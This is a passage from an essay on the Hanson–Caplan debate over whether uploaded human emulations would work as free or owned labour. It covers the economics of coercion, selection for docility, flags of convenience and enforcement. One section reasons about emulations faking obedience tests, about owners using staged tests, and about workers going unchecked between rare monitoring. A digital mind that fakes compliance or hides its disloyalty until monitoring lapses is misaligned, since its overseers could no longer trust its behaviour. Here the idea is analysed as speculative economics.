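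Comparing a worker's output with a copy's doesn't work when the job involves someone outside the owner's control. An accountant's meeting with a nervous client happens once, and a second copy can't attend it. The comparison also fails when good and bad work look alike for years. If the accountant advises a firm to restructure its pension scheme, nobody may know for a decade whether she was right, and a second opinion from her duplicate would contain the same mistakes. In those jobs the owner has to rely on her wanting to do well. Hanson asked who thought torture would make the world's most productive people more productive in the long run, and Caplan answered, "If they're not free to quit, I think exactly that." He gave no example beyond the Soviet one.

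### What force does to output and monitoring costs

Several of these tools would give an owner no advantage over a free competitor. A free emulation who doesn't mind ending could let her employer restart her from a rested state every hour. Free copy families could test thousands of training methods on volunteers. Because s compares an owned worker with a free one, restarts and trials raise s only to the extent that free workers refuse them.

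The owner is left with methods that free workers would never agree to, mainly fear, repeated persuasion and unwanted edits. These raise s in jobs where effort matters most and the owner can check the result, but lower it in jobs that need care or initiative. Copying reduces m in almost every job, because the owner can break one worker instead of a million and test a sample instead of watching everyone. The reduction is smallest in jobs where nobody can measure the quality of the work.

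The table applies the break-even formula, (c + m) / s, to four accounting jobs with a running cost of $10 a year. The values of s and m are guesses that follow the pattern of the evidence, and nobody has measured them.

| Job | s | m | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 1.2 | $0.50 | $8.75 |
| Preparing tax returns | 0.95 | $1 | $11.58 |
| Advising clients | 0.7 | $4 | $20 |
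| Researching new tax schemes | 0.5 | $10 | $40 |

If these guesses are about right, owned workers would take over invoice checking even at the lowest possible wage, because their owners could sell the work for less than it costs to run a free copy. At a wage of $12, an owner would earn about 40 cents a year from a tax preparer, which a small fine or an occasional act of sabotage would wipe out, and would lose money on an adviser or a researcher.

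Cheap coercion would therefore help Caplan's case most in routine work, so the size of that sector matters a great deal. Hanson expects automation to advance and jobs to become more complex. If he is right, ordinary software would take over routine tasks such as invoice checking, because it costs less than any emulation and requires no coercion. Emulations would then be left mostly with the jobs in which force works worst.

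## Docility or self-motivation: which minds each regime would multiply

If force works badly in the jobs that remain, an owner could look for workers who don't need to be forced. Hanson and Caplan both think that most emulations would be copies of a small number of people, selected by competition. Hanson expects the winners to be capable people who want to work, while Caplan expects them to be obedient. Much depends on who chooses, because a free worker, a lender and an owner would each look for something different.

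### How small differences add up

Suppose two copy families start with one copy each, and one grows by 5 percent per period while the other grows by 4 percent. After 500 periods, the faster family has about 39 billion copies and the slower one has about 330 million, which is less than 1 percent of the total. Even if the faster family had started as one copy in a thousand, it would make up half of the population after about 720 periods.

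How long this takes depends on how fast the emulation economy would grow, which Hanson and Caplan dispute. Hanson expects it to double about once a month. A family that grows by 5 percent a period doubles every 14 periods, so if it also doubled monthly, 500 periods would take about three years. Caplan, in his first review of the book, called this forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. If a period is a year, the same change would take five centuries.

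But one lineage can replace another without any growth. Shulman argues that when wages barely cover running costs, a lineage with a modest productivity advantage could outbid its rivals for hardware until they could no longer afford to run. An owner could make the switch faster by loading a better template into all of his machines in an afternoon.

Copying also passes on values more exactly than raising children does. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the Hutterites, an American religious group, had averaged nine children per family for a century. A group like that could eventually outnumber everyone else, but human generations are slow and some children reject their parents' way of life. A copy starts work at once with all of the original's values, so Hanson thinks copying would make Darwinian selection of human values a powerful force again.

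Selection acts on differences, and the members of a copy family start out identical. Hanson suggested that they would try hard to be different, and claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart. The evidence for the claim about twins is weak. Thomas Bouchard's Minnesota study found in 1990 that identical twins raised apart had personalities about as similar as those of identical twins raised together. If copies also stay much alike, most selection would be between families, and the choice of people to scan would matter more than anything that happened to their copies.

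### Free workers and their lenders

An emulation who owns herself decides whether to make another copy, so the capable workers who will accept the lowest wages soon outnumber the rest. Hanson expects the largest share of wealth to go to families whose choices bring them the highest long-term return, not simply to those who copy themselves most.

Suppose each copy in a family of a hundred has $2 a year to spare. If the family spends the $200 on holidays, it stays at a hundred. If it likes company and buys extra copies for an overcrowded trade, it has more members this year but must evict some when their wages don't cover their running costs. If it spends the money on training that raises its wages, it can pay for more copies every year afterwards. Hanson expects leisure to survive only to the extent that it makes people more productive.

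Attitudes to death would change for the same reason. Imagine that a hundred copies of one person each try a risky new business. Ninety run out of money and lose their hardware, but each of the other ten earns enough to support 15 copies, so the family grows from 100 to 150. Someone who regards each failure as a death would never allow this, so her family would stay at 100. Legal freedom would therefore favor people who think a short, hard life is worth having and don't much mind losing one of several copies, instead of preserving ordinary human values.

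Most copies would need a loan to start, so lenders would also influence which minds multiply. In the earlier example, a copy borrows $30,000 at 10 percent over ten years and costs about $9,900 a year to run. If lenders lose the whole balance whenever a copy defaults, and 1 percent of a family's borrowers default each year, lenders have to charge 11.1 percent to get the same return. That adds about $240 to each copy's yearly costs. If 5 percent default, lenders have to charge 15.8 percent, which adds about $1,280. A copy from the family with the higher default rate therefore needs about 10 percent more income to survive. When wages are close to the running cost, that could drive her family out of the market.

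Hanson wrote that investors would seek out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because those people would be the most likely to repay. But a lender has no reason to care whether a borrower obeys her boss. A copy who leaves a bad employer for one who pays more is a safer borrower than one who stays out of obedience. Lending would mostly multiply people who live cheaply and keep promises. Lenders might also prefer people who would be ashamed to go bankrupt, and then a legal right to bankruptcy would protect fewer copies each year because fewer would use it.

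### Obedient property and loyal families

An owner would look for a worker who obeys when nobody is watching and doesn't try to leave. In a July 2016 post, Caplan wrote that emulations would be "like farm animals", bred for docility, so humans would have little reason to fear an organized rebellion.

But owners don't always choose what pays best. Hanson's *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* describes a 1980 collection of advice that American slaveholders wrote for each other. The slaveholders demanded much the same work from everyone of a similar age, sex and health, even those who could do more. Yet they made a great many rules about when to get up, what to wear, who could marry whom and which church to attend, most of which had little to do with shirking, theft or escape. They also warned against letting slaves visit other plantations, where they might learn of more lenient rules. Hanson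 thinks the owners were displaying dominance. If owners of emulations behaved the same way, they would choose more deferential workers than profit required, and an owner who cared only about output could undercut them.

Shulman's superorganisms, the copy families whose members would die for the family's aims, would instead select for loyalty to those aims. The family would copy only saved states that had passed exhaustive psychological tests of loyalty, as well as the staged situations and software checks that an owner could use. Shulman thinks some living people already have suitable views. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives a teletransporter that destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

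Even an emulation who cares only about her own future would have a reason to make her copies loyal to each other. If she is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, the most reliable way to get what she wants is for each to care about the other. Many rounds of copying could produce a family that places almost no value on any one member. Shulman imagines a war in which a surprise attack succeeds but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attackers. A nation of ordinary people would be horrified by the prospect, while such a family, or superorganism, would treat the loss as routine and make new copies.

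Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that this much loyalty is worthwhile. Evolution has already adapted people to be loyal to small teams, so making them much more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. A family that restarts everyone from one saved state also can't combine what its members learned in different jobs, and the best all-round copy may be worse at every task than a specialist. He thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the same benefits, because a person can agree before being copied that the copy's life will end when she can't pay for it. That would require some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than selecting for devotion would.

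This is a good objection to families that cover a whole economy. It is weaker for a single trade. Hanson concedes that the workers in a trade might all be copies of one intensively trained emulation, who would agree on values more easily than strangers would.

A firm that owns only a template depends on each copy accepting its offer, so it would keep the templates whose copies accept and stay.

| Regime | Who chooses | The test | What spreads | Likely change in values |
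|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ownership | the worker | Will she accept copies at the going wage, and do they earn a good long-term return? | willingness to work hard for little | less attachment to leisure, less fear of a copy's ending |
| Debt | lenders | Does the family repay? | reliability and thrift | debts feel like moral duties |
| Ownership | the owner | Does she obey unwatched, and stay? | docility, or skill at faking it | less desire for independence |
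| Family ownership | the family | Would she die for the others? | loyalty to the family | single copies matter little |
| Firm holds only the template | the firm, then each copy | Does she take the job and keep it? | contentment with the job | fewer wishes the job can't satisfy |

### An audit of five pages

Caplan calls the minds most likely to be copied "robot-like". In his first review, he asked why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. This description combines wanting to work with doing what one is told, two traits that often occur separately. Many ambitious people who work very long hours hate taking orders.

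Caplan (2016) later wrote that if firms copied such people and treated them as slaves, at least 90 percent of the details in *The Age of Em* would be wrong. Compared with what tenured social scientists would have written on the same subject, he ranked the book at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for number of forecasts.

Hanson thought that most of the book didn't depend on docility, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, quoted 23 passages, and lowered his estimate of how much was wrong to 80 percent.

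Hanson then counted Caplan's verdicts in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside two passages that he thought Caplan had misread, one that depended on the meaning of "participate", and one that Caplan said he couldn't judge. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected 12, so by Caplan's verdicts the book was 63 percent wrong. Six of the rejections depended on emulations being robot-like, and without that premise Hanson put the figure at 31 percent.

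Most of the gap between 80 and 63 percent comes from how vague statements are scored. Caplan marked three of the seven accepted passages "Very vague, but ok". If those three earn no credit, only four of the 23 passages are right, an error rate of 83 percent, which is close to his 80. Hanson's error rate of 31 percent is favorable to him because it counts all six robot-like passages as correct. Leaving them out gives six wrong out of 13, or 46 percent.

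About a third of the audited passages depend on docility. This is only a rough guide to the whole book, because the sample is small and another five pages could easily have moved the total by 20 points. In the passages that do depend on it, Caplan says emulations would be upset only by doing a bad job for their owners, would not form families or disagree with each other, and would never make excuses. He cites no research for any of this. The audit isn't evidence about what emulations would be like, since his opinion decides every verdict.

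Hanson's position is closer to Caplan's than the percentages suggest. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he grants that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week in the early nineteenth century, and modern employees accept far more ranking and supervision than foragers or farmers would have tolerated. Both groups are still recognisably human, and he expects emulations to be too.

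### What employers and slave buyers have wanted

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). In his review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that researchers group docility with words such as "submissive" and "pliant". People who score high on this cluster tend to be more neurotic, somewhat more agreeable, and less open to new ideas. He concludes that employers have little reason to look for docility, since neurotic people are less productive.

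Recent research supports the direction of his claim, but the effects are small. In 2022 Ethan Zell and Tara Lesick combined 54 meta-analyses of personality and performance, some of them about students. Performance had a correlation of about 0.19 with conscientiousness, 0.13 with openness, 0.10 with agreeableness and −0.12 with neuroticism. Someone one standard deviation above average in neuroticism and agreeableness, and one below in openness, would perform about 0.15 standard deviations worse than average (−0.12 + 0.10 − 0.13), ignoring overlap between the traits. If a standard deviation is worth a fifth of an average worker's output, that is a loss of 3 percent. An owner would accept that loss if docility saved him more on monitoring.

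Michael Wilmot and Deniz Ones reviewed the research on agreeableness in the same year and found that agreeable people work better in teams but set lower goals and produce fewer results on their own. This would matter a good deal for someone developing a new product but little for an invoice clerk.

These studies cover free employees with ordinary personalities, and often measure performance by a supervisor's rating, so they can't show how an extremely docile person would work for an owner. Averages also matter less to an employer who needs only one person to copy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that docility and neuroticism have a correlation of 0.4. Among the 100 most docile people in a group of 1,000, about 22 would be calmer than the average person. An owner could scan one of those 22 and copy her a million times, so the link with neuroticism would limit him very little.

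Hanson found no data on what slave buyers thought of docility, but he found that buyers in the American South paid more for men, light-skinned people, craftsmen, and slaves whose sellers guaranteed that they were healthy and would not run away. They paid less for a slave whose owner had chosen to sell than for one whose owner had been forced to. He infers that docility was not a priority. But not running away is an important part of docility, and buyers probably distrusted voluntary sales partly because owners sold people who gave them trouble. The evidence supports Caplan more than Hanson allows, although it comes mostly from a market for field hands.

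Hanson's stronger argument is about which people do the best work. He asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who are robot-like in this sense, and Caplan hasn't. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, predicted that firms would drug emulations and remove their interest in anything but the task at hand. Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that workers who attend only to immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships. He added that Alexander, who has a demanding medical job and still writes long essays, is the sort of person firms would want to copy as he is.

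This is persuasive for jobs like Alexander's, but the comparison is biased toward Hanson's side, because the most productive people in a free economy got there by choosing their projects and pushing themselves forward. An equally able but docile person might have spent her career in a job someone else chose for her, and nobody would think of her as an example. Hanson's argument shows that initiative helps people succeed in today's careers, but it doesn't show that a docile person couldn't do excellent work under someone with good judgement.

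### Foxes bred for tameness

Caplan's comparison with farm animals raises the question of what else changes when people select for obedience. In the best-known experiment, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes from fur farms in Siberia in 1959. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut tested how each young fox reacted to a person and bred only the tamest, usually no more than about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females. Trut reported in 1999 that the tamest class, foxes that whimpered for attention and licked their handlers, had grown from 18 percent of the tenth generation to 70 to 80 percent of the foxes at the time she wrote.

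Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, spotted coats or curly tails, but some of these traits probably existed before the experiment. The foxes were descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already been selecting them for decades, and old photographs from the farms show similar coats. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues used this history to challenge many biologists' conclusion that selecting for tameness produces a whole set of other changes.

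For an employer, the effect of selecting for tameness on ability matters more than its effect on appearance. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that tame fox cubs were as good as puppies at using a person's gestures to find hidden food, and better than ordinary farm foxes, although nobody had bred them for this skill. So selecting for tameness doesn't have to make an animal stupid, and may make it better at understanding what people want. But the result isn't evidence about initiative, which Hanson expects docile workers to lack.

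Breeding, unlike copying, also combines genes from different parents in every generation, which is how Belyaev's foxes became tamer than almost all of the animals he started with. If a firm scans a thousand people and copies them, its most docile worker is the most docile of the thousand, and her skills, habits and sense of humour come with her. Firms could get beyond that limit only by editing minds, or by training many copies and keeping the most obedient. Caplan's word "bred" therefore fits the start of the emulation economy less well than a later stage, when owners could reliably alter minds.

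### Passing the obedience test

Unlike a fox being tested for tameness, an emulated accountant would know why a firm was testing her obedience, and would have a strong reason to pass even if she weren't docile.

In his 1845 autobiography, Frederick Douglass describes Colonel Lloyd, a Maryland planter who owned so many people that he didn't know them all by sight. Lloyd met one of them on the road and asked how Colonel Lloyd treated him. The man didn't recognise his owner and said that he was treated badly. A few weeks later, an overseer had him chained and sold to a Georgia trader for complaining. Douglass says that this was partly why slaves who were asked about their masters almost always said that they were content.

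An owner selecting templates would face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose one volunteer in a hundred is docile, and the owner's test passes 95 percent of the docile volunteers and 10 percent of the others, who fake their way through. Out of 10,000 volunteers, 95 docile people and 990 pretenders would pass, so fewer than one in ten of those he selected would be docile. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the same people can fake it every time.

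An emulation's owner has better methods than Lloyd did. Shulman's staged situations would catch more pretenders if the emulation didn't know which were staged, and restarting her from a saved state would keep her from learning to recognise them. But the harder the tests are, the better the remaining liars will be. Mistakes also have worse consequences because the owner copies whoever passes, so misjudging one template produces a million workers with the same secret, instead of the single runaway a planter would have had.

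A pretender who thinks any moment could be a test may work faithfully for years, and if she never finds a safe opportunity, her owner gets the same work as he would from a docile person. The arrangement fails when he stops checking or when she becomes valuable enough to be trusted with something important. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's July 2016 post, pointed out that if a human checked on ordinary emulations once a day, each would experience three or four years between checks, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. The fastest managers could experience thousands of years. So the owner would need other emulations to do the checking, and McCluskey expects emulated managers to sympathise with their workers, much as human managers do.

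Self-motivated workers also need testing, because people exaggerate their enthusiasm when they want a job. But a free worker who loses interest can quit, which alerts her employer, whereas an owned worker has to hide losing interest.

### A few hundred brains

Both sides expect a small pool of originals. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks that a few hundred to a thousand people would supply the whole emulation economy, most of them among the most productive people alive. In 1994 he thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen originals might fill almost every kind of job, because they would have more experience than later arrivals and employers would already know their work. He expects the first people copied to be high earners at the peak of their careers, followed soon by the most promising young children.

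A small pool limits how much docility an owner can get without losing skill. Suppose skill and docility are unrelated, and firms have scanned 1,000 people. The most skilled will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in skill. An owner who gives equal weight to docility will choose someone about 2.3 above average in each. If a standard deviation of skill is again worth 20 percent of an average person's output, the most skilled person produces about 1.65 times the average and the owner's choice about 1.46 times. The owned worker's relative output, s, is then about 0.88. Even if she needs no monitoring and costs $10 a year to run, her owner breaks even only at a wage of about $11.30 a year.

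Someone 2.3 standard deviations above average in docility is also not very unusual. About one person in 90 is at least that docile, and such people have friends, opinions and bad moods. If the firms had scanned only 30 people, the person the owner chose would be about 1.4 standard deviations above average, and one person in 13 is at least that docile. Caplan's workers with "little human personality" would have to come from a much larger pool, or from an owner who cared about almost nothing except obedience.

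The calculation ignores the fact that free firms also have to select for more than skill. Their workers must be willing to copy themselves for a subsistence wage. If such people are as rare as docile ones, free firms give up just as much skill and the owner's disadvantage disappears. Hanson's argument requires this willingness to be much more common than docility. That is plausible, since many people take hard jobs for little money while very few would accept having no say in anything. But people who would also agree to be copied and destructively scanned might be a strange group.

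### Workers who would stay anyway

Hanson argues in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would be worth a large sacrifice of other qualities only if rebellion were frequent and expensive. Slavery would then be expensive too, because owners would have to pay for either the rebellions or workers too docile to be creative, while free workers would bring neither expense. Caplan replies that docile slaves are more profitable than "slaves with attitude", but this comparison leaves out free workers, who would compete with both.

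His argument has a further problem if owners do find what they want. A reader of his July 2016 post asked why firms wouldn't simply copy people who enjoy servitude. Another replied that the American Constitution bans involuntary servitude, so by definition nobody could enjoy slavery. That is a quibble about words, but the economic point behind it is that owning a worker who never wants to leave gives a firm only insurance against a change of mind. The firm has to weigh that against the legal risk and the loss of customers who would rather not buy from slaveholders.

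Ownership is therefore most profitable when the worker is a different sort of person, one who would leave if she could but works well while she can't. An owner who selected only for docility would pass over many such people. Frederick Douglass had tried to escape once before he began caulking ships, yet he did the work well enough to earn a skilled man's wage for Hugh Auld.

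## Running emulations where the law allows it, or where nobody looks

Frederick Douglass escaped slavery by reaching another state, and an owner of emulations could escape a ban on owning them by moving them to another country. If a country declared every emulation a free person, a firm there that owned the accountant's template could send the file to a country that still treated her as property, run her copies there, and keep selling her work to the same clients. Human clients would not notice the distance, because a signal takes about a sixth of a second to travel from London to Singapore and back. An emulated client running at a thousand times human speed would experience that delay as nearly three minutes, so the copies could prepare his tax return but could not easily discuss it with him.

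Hanson wrote in 1994 that frightened voters might get uploading banned, but that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, somebody would develop it elsewhere and the ban would only delay it. He thought delay would make things worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the change would then be more sudden. His argument is about banning emulations altogether. A country that bans only owning them still has emulated workers, and falls behind a permissive country only if owned workers can do something that free ones can't.

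### Whether a permissive country would outgrow the rest

Shulman thinks small differences between national rules could matter a great deal, because an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. A country that allowed more productive arrangements could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their rules to prevent this, or the leading country might impose its values on them, by force if necessary.

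Suppose a permissive country's economy doubles every three weeks and a strict country's every four. If they start equal, after a year the first has doubled about 17.3 times and the second 13 times, so the permissive economy is about 20 times larger. If they doubled every 15 and 20 years instead, the same gap would take 260 years to open, giving the strict country generations to respond. So the danger depends heavily on Hanson's growth forecast, which Caplan rejects.

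The permissive country's advantage also depends on owned workers being more productive than free ones. Shulman's argument concerns copies who willingly accept deletion for the sake of their family, and a country could allow that without letting anyone own them. Suppose each economy puts all its surplus into more machines, so that its growth depends on how much work it gets out of each one. If free workers double their economy every three weeks and owned workers do on average 70 percent as much work, the slave economy doubles only every 4.3 weeks. If the two start at the same size, the free economy is about 37 times larger after a year. The permissive country grows faster only if its owned workers outperform free ones across the whole economy, and the evidence on coercion suggests that they would do so mainly in routine jobs.

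Competition between countries threatens the hours and pay of free emulations much more than their freedom. If the strict country adopted Hughes's limit of 50 hours a week while emulations elsewhere worked 84, each machine would do about 60 percent as much paid work, and its economy would double every five weeks instead of every three. After a year, a rival economy that started at the same size would be more than a hundred times larger. The gap would be smaller if investors in the strict country owned shares in firms abroad, or if its own firms could copy foreign methods.

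A permissive country would also risk violence at home. Hanson warned in 1994 that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled. He thought it might be "especially unwise" to treat uploads as property. A small state that hosted a million owned emulations for foreign customers would face this risk itself, because they would all run on its power grid.

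### Ships under foreign flags

Shipowners already choose which country's law applies to their workers. According to *Flags of Convenience*, from the ITF, the international federation of transport unions, a ship is under the law of the country where its owner registers it, which may have little or no connection with the owner. *Maritime and other transport*, from the UN trade agency UNCTAD, lists Greece, China and Japan as the countries whose owners held the largest fleets at the start of 2026, while the largest registers were those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. The ten largest registers open to foreign owners hold 55 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, according to the ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Greece, despite its place among the largest owners, has only 789 ships under its own flag.

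If emulation hosting followed the same pattern as ship registration, most emulations might run in a few small countries. But standards at sea have not fallen to the lowest that any country would accept. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found that port inspectors, unions and trade restrictions kept poorly run ships away from profitable business, which pushed the open registers to raise their standards. Some traditional maritime countries lowered theirs by creating second registers with looser rules. She concludes that standards moved towards the middle.

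The present state of the registers roughly supports her view. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each have at most one potential negative mark out of 19. The International Chamber of Shipping, which compiles the table, represents shipowners and has a reason to be generous. Lloyd's List notes that Panama is on the Paris port inspectors' grey list but on the Tokyo inspectors' white list. Unions have also managed to regulate about 29 percent of shipping under flags of convenience, according to *Trade union regime formation under the conditions of globalization*, though that study concludes that this depended on conditions in transport and would not work in other industries.

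Some owners have instead moved further out of reach. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* describes a surge, as governments tightened the rules, in ships that hop from flag to flag and in the "shadow fleet" that carries cargo in defiance of sanctions. Pressure works much better on owners who want to trade with respectable ports than on those whose customers don't care about the rules.

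Inspectors can also board a ship when it enters a port and talk to the crew, but a tax return prepared by an owned emulation arrives as a file, which gives them no access to the worker. To get the same leverage, a strict country would have to require foreign suppliers of emulated labour to open their server rooms to inspectors before selling to its residents.

### A data haven in the North Sea

HavenCo tried to offer computers a lenient jurisdiction, as Liberia does for ships. A group of American entrepreneurs set it up in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast that its occupier, Roy Bates, had declared a sovereign state. Grimmelmann (2012) recounts in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* that the company offered to host data that other countries' courts wanted to seize or suppress, and that its founders thought revenue could reach $65 million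 by the end of the third year.

It attracted about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Hosting there cost about ten times as much as on land. The firm that ran its cable link went bankrupt, and the satellite connection that replaced the cable carried 128 kilobits a second. At that speed, a one-petabyte emulation would take almost 2,000 years to transfer.

Customers stayed away mainly for legal and commercial reasons, not because of the technical problems. A company that keeps its files on Sealand is still under the law of every country where it does business, and a judge there can order it to produce the files and jail managers who refuse. It also needs banks and a local company to take payments. Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks". Similarly, if the accountant's owner lived in the strict country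 or sold to clients there, a court could order him to free her wherever she was running.

Grimmelmann also argues that HavenCo suffered from having too little law. In late 2002 it agreed with Sealand's ruling family on a plan to restructure its debts. By Lackey's account, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept the servers. Bates's son Michael disputes this, but Lackey had nowhere to take his complaint. An owner of emulations would be in a worse position, because a host who threw him out could also keep running the workers, with no court to stop it.

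So a useful haven for owners would have to be a working country, with courts, reliable power and several data cables. Such a country also has exports and foreign bank accounts that other governments can threaten. HavenCo's failure is weak evidence about how such a country would fare. Antigua, which licensed online casinos, did well enough to take the United States to the World Trade Organization for discriminating against its casinos, and it won in 2005. The judges accepted that a government may restrict gambling to protect public morals, but American law appeared to let domestic firms take online bets on horse races that foreign firms could not. A country that refused work by owned emulations would have a stronger legal case if it also banned owned emulations at home.

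### Import bans

The closest existing measure is a ban on importing goods made with forced labour. The United States has had one since 1930, but until Congress removed the exception in 2016, goods could still enter if American producers couldn't meet the demand. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang involved forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The same presumption applies to goods from a list of companies.

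By August 2025 officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion and refused entry to more than 10,000 of them. Many banned goods still got through. In 2024 two testing firms, Stratum Reservoir and Applied DNA Sciences, reported finding Xinjiang cotton in 19 percent of the products they tested from American and international retailers. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University found in 2023 that several large solar manufacturers kept Xinjiang materials out of panels for the American market but still used them in panels for other countries. Official Chinese figures for the programmes that move rural people in Xinjiang into state-arranged jobs kept rising after the act took effect. The ban has reduced American imports of goods made with forced labour, but there is little sign that it has reduced forced labour itself.

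In 2024 the European Union adopted its own regulation on products made with forced labour. It applies from December 2027, so it has no results yet. It covers products from anywhere, including the EU, but the authorities have to prove that a product involved forced labour.

Neither law would do much about emulations as it stands. Both cover goods, but most of what an emulation produces would be a service delivered as data. Both also rely on a definition of forced labour as work exacted from a "person", so they would protect the accountant only if it counts as one. A strict country could settle both points by statute and apply the Uyghur presumption to every supplier in a permissive jurisdiction. The presumption would matter even more for emulations than for cotton, because chemical tests can help show where cotton grew, but no such test could show who prepared a tax return. Suppliers could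 still split their output as the solar firms did, selling the work of free emulations to strict countries and the work of owned ones to everyone else.

### An emulation on free soil

Even if a country bans imports of the work, the worker might cross the border herself. In 1769 Charles Steuart, a customs official, brought an enslaved man named James Somerset from Boston to England. Somerset left him two years later. Steuart had him seized and put in irons on a ship bound for Jamaica, to be sold there. Lord Mansfield, England's chief justice, ordered Somerset's release in 1772. He held that slavery was "so odious" that only positive law could support it, and that no English law allowed a master to seize a slave and send him abroad for sale. The ruling was narrower than many people believed, and some people remained enslaved in England afterwards.

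Some American states later applied a stronger rule. In 1852 Jonathan and Juliet Lemmon were taking eight slaves from Virginia to Texas and stopped in New York to change ships. A judge freed all eight, and the state's highest court upheld the decision in 1860. But the rule did not protect runaways, because the Constitution required free states to return them. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a federal commissioner earned $10 for sending a person back and $5 for letting them go.

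Under the Lemmon rule, a copy of the accountant would become free as soon as her owner started her on a server in a free country, so he would keep her at home and export only her work. If she escaped by sending herself to a free country, her freedom would depend on what the two countries had agreed. The free country would be unlikely to sign a treaty to return fugitive emulations, but her owner might get much the same result by calling her pirated software and asking a court to erase the copy. The free country could prevent this by providing that a running emulation is never an infringing copy, since copyright treaties generally leave each country to apply its own law on what it protects.

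Her owner would also lose less from her escape than Steuart lost from Somerset's, because the owner would still have the file she left behind. Free soil would thus add free emulations without reducing the number of slaves. But it would also produce witnesses, since each fugitive would remember how the firm treated her.

A stored file is a harder case. If an owner kept all his templates in a free country's data centres and ran them only abroad, he would get the protection of its courts and engineers without ever running a slave there. A legislature could close this gap by banning the storage of emulations for foreign owners, but firms that host encrypted files would often not know what they were storing.

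An emulation freed by moving to another jurisdiction might lose that freedom by returning. Grace Jones, an enslaved woman from Antigua, spent about a year in England with her mistress and went back in 1823. An English admiralty judge, Lord Stowell, ruled in 1827 that English law had suspended her slavery only while she was in England. Similarly, if an emulated accountant freed this way sent a copy of herself back to visit a friend, the copy could be property on arrival.

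### Hidden copies at home

An owner might be able to hide emulations without moving them abroad. Grimmelmann notes that professional criminals had little use for HavenCo because they could use a stolen credit card to rent a server from a firm that had thousands. On Overcoming Bias and in his debate with Hughes, Hanson expressed doubts about high legal wages because he thought hidden copies would be hard to find without searching every computer. He had pointed out in 1994 that cryptography could conceal such copies.

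At first, emulations would be hard to hide because they would need so much hardware. A leading AI chip does roughly 2.5 million billion low-precision calculations a second and draws about a kilowatt. If an emulation running at human speed needed ten billion billion calculations a second, it would take some 4,000 chips and four megawatts, as much power as a few thousand homes use, and would cost around $25 million a year. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all such chips, so governments could track them, though not perfectly. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its median estimate of 140,000 chips would be enough for about 35 emulations.

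Nobody would enslave an emulated accountant who cost $25 million a year to run. By the time she cost $100,000, the hardware would be about 250 times cheaper. If its power use had fallen in proportion, one copy would draw about 16 kilowatts and fit in a rack or two, and a firm with 10,000 hidden copies would need 160 megawatts, which is hard to disguise. Hanson uses a running cost of $10 a year as an example. At that cost, she would draw only about 11 watts, assuming half of the money went on electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour, and 10,000 copies would use about as much power as an office building. Control over chips would be most effective in the early years and might do little in the world Hanson describes.

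Inspectors would only have to find enough hidden copies to make slavery unprofitable. The table assumes that a hidden worker does 90 percent as much work as a free one and costs $10 a year to run and $2 to monitor, and that the owner pays a $1,000 fine for each copy found.

| Free worker's wage | Yearly profit on a hidden copy | Share inspectors must catch each year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $6 | 0.6% |
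| $40 | $24 | 2.4% |
| $100 | $78 | 7.8% |
| $1,000 | $888 | 88.8% |

These figures support Hanson's doubts about raising wages more than about tenfold, but not his suggestion that wages must fall close to subsistence. If wages were ten times the running cost, inspectors would have to catch about one hidden copy in 13 every year. At a hundred times, they would have to catch nearly all of them. Larger fines would lower the share that inspectors have to catch, but only for owners who could pay them.

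Hanson and Hughes argued about how far cheaper enforcement could help. Hughes said he broke the speed limit every day driving to work and had received two tickets in ten years. He said that using police officers to catch every speeder would cost too much, but cameras or trackers in cars could do it cheaply, and voters could then decide whether they really wanted the limit enforced. He expected computers to make labour inspection cheaper in the same way.

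### Registers, informers and inspectors

Hanson conceded that an alternative to searching every computer was to estimate how many workers a product or service must have taken. A register of copies would make this practical. If every legal copy had to sign its work, and the register recorded how fast each one ran, an auditor could notice that one accountant had signed 50 times as many tax returns as she had time to prepare. The method would work better for tax returns than for research, because nobody can tell how long a good idea should take.

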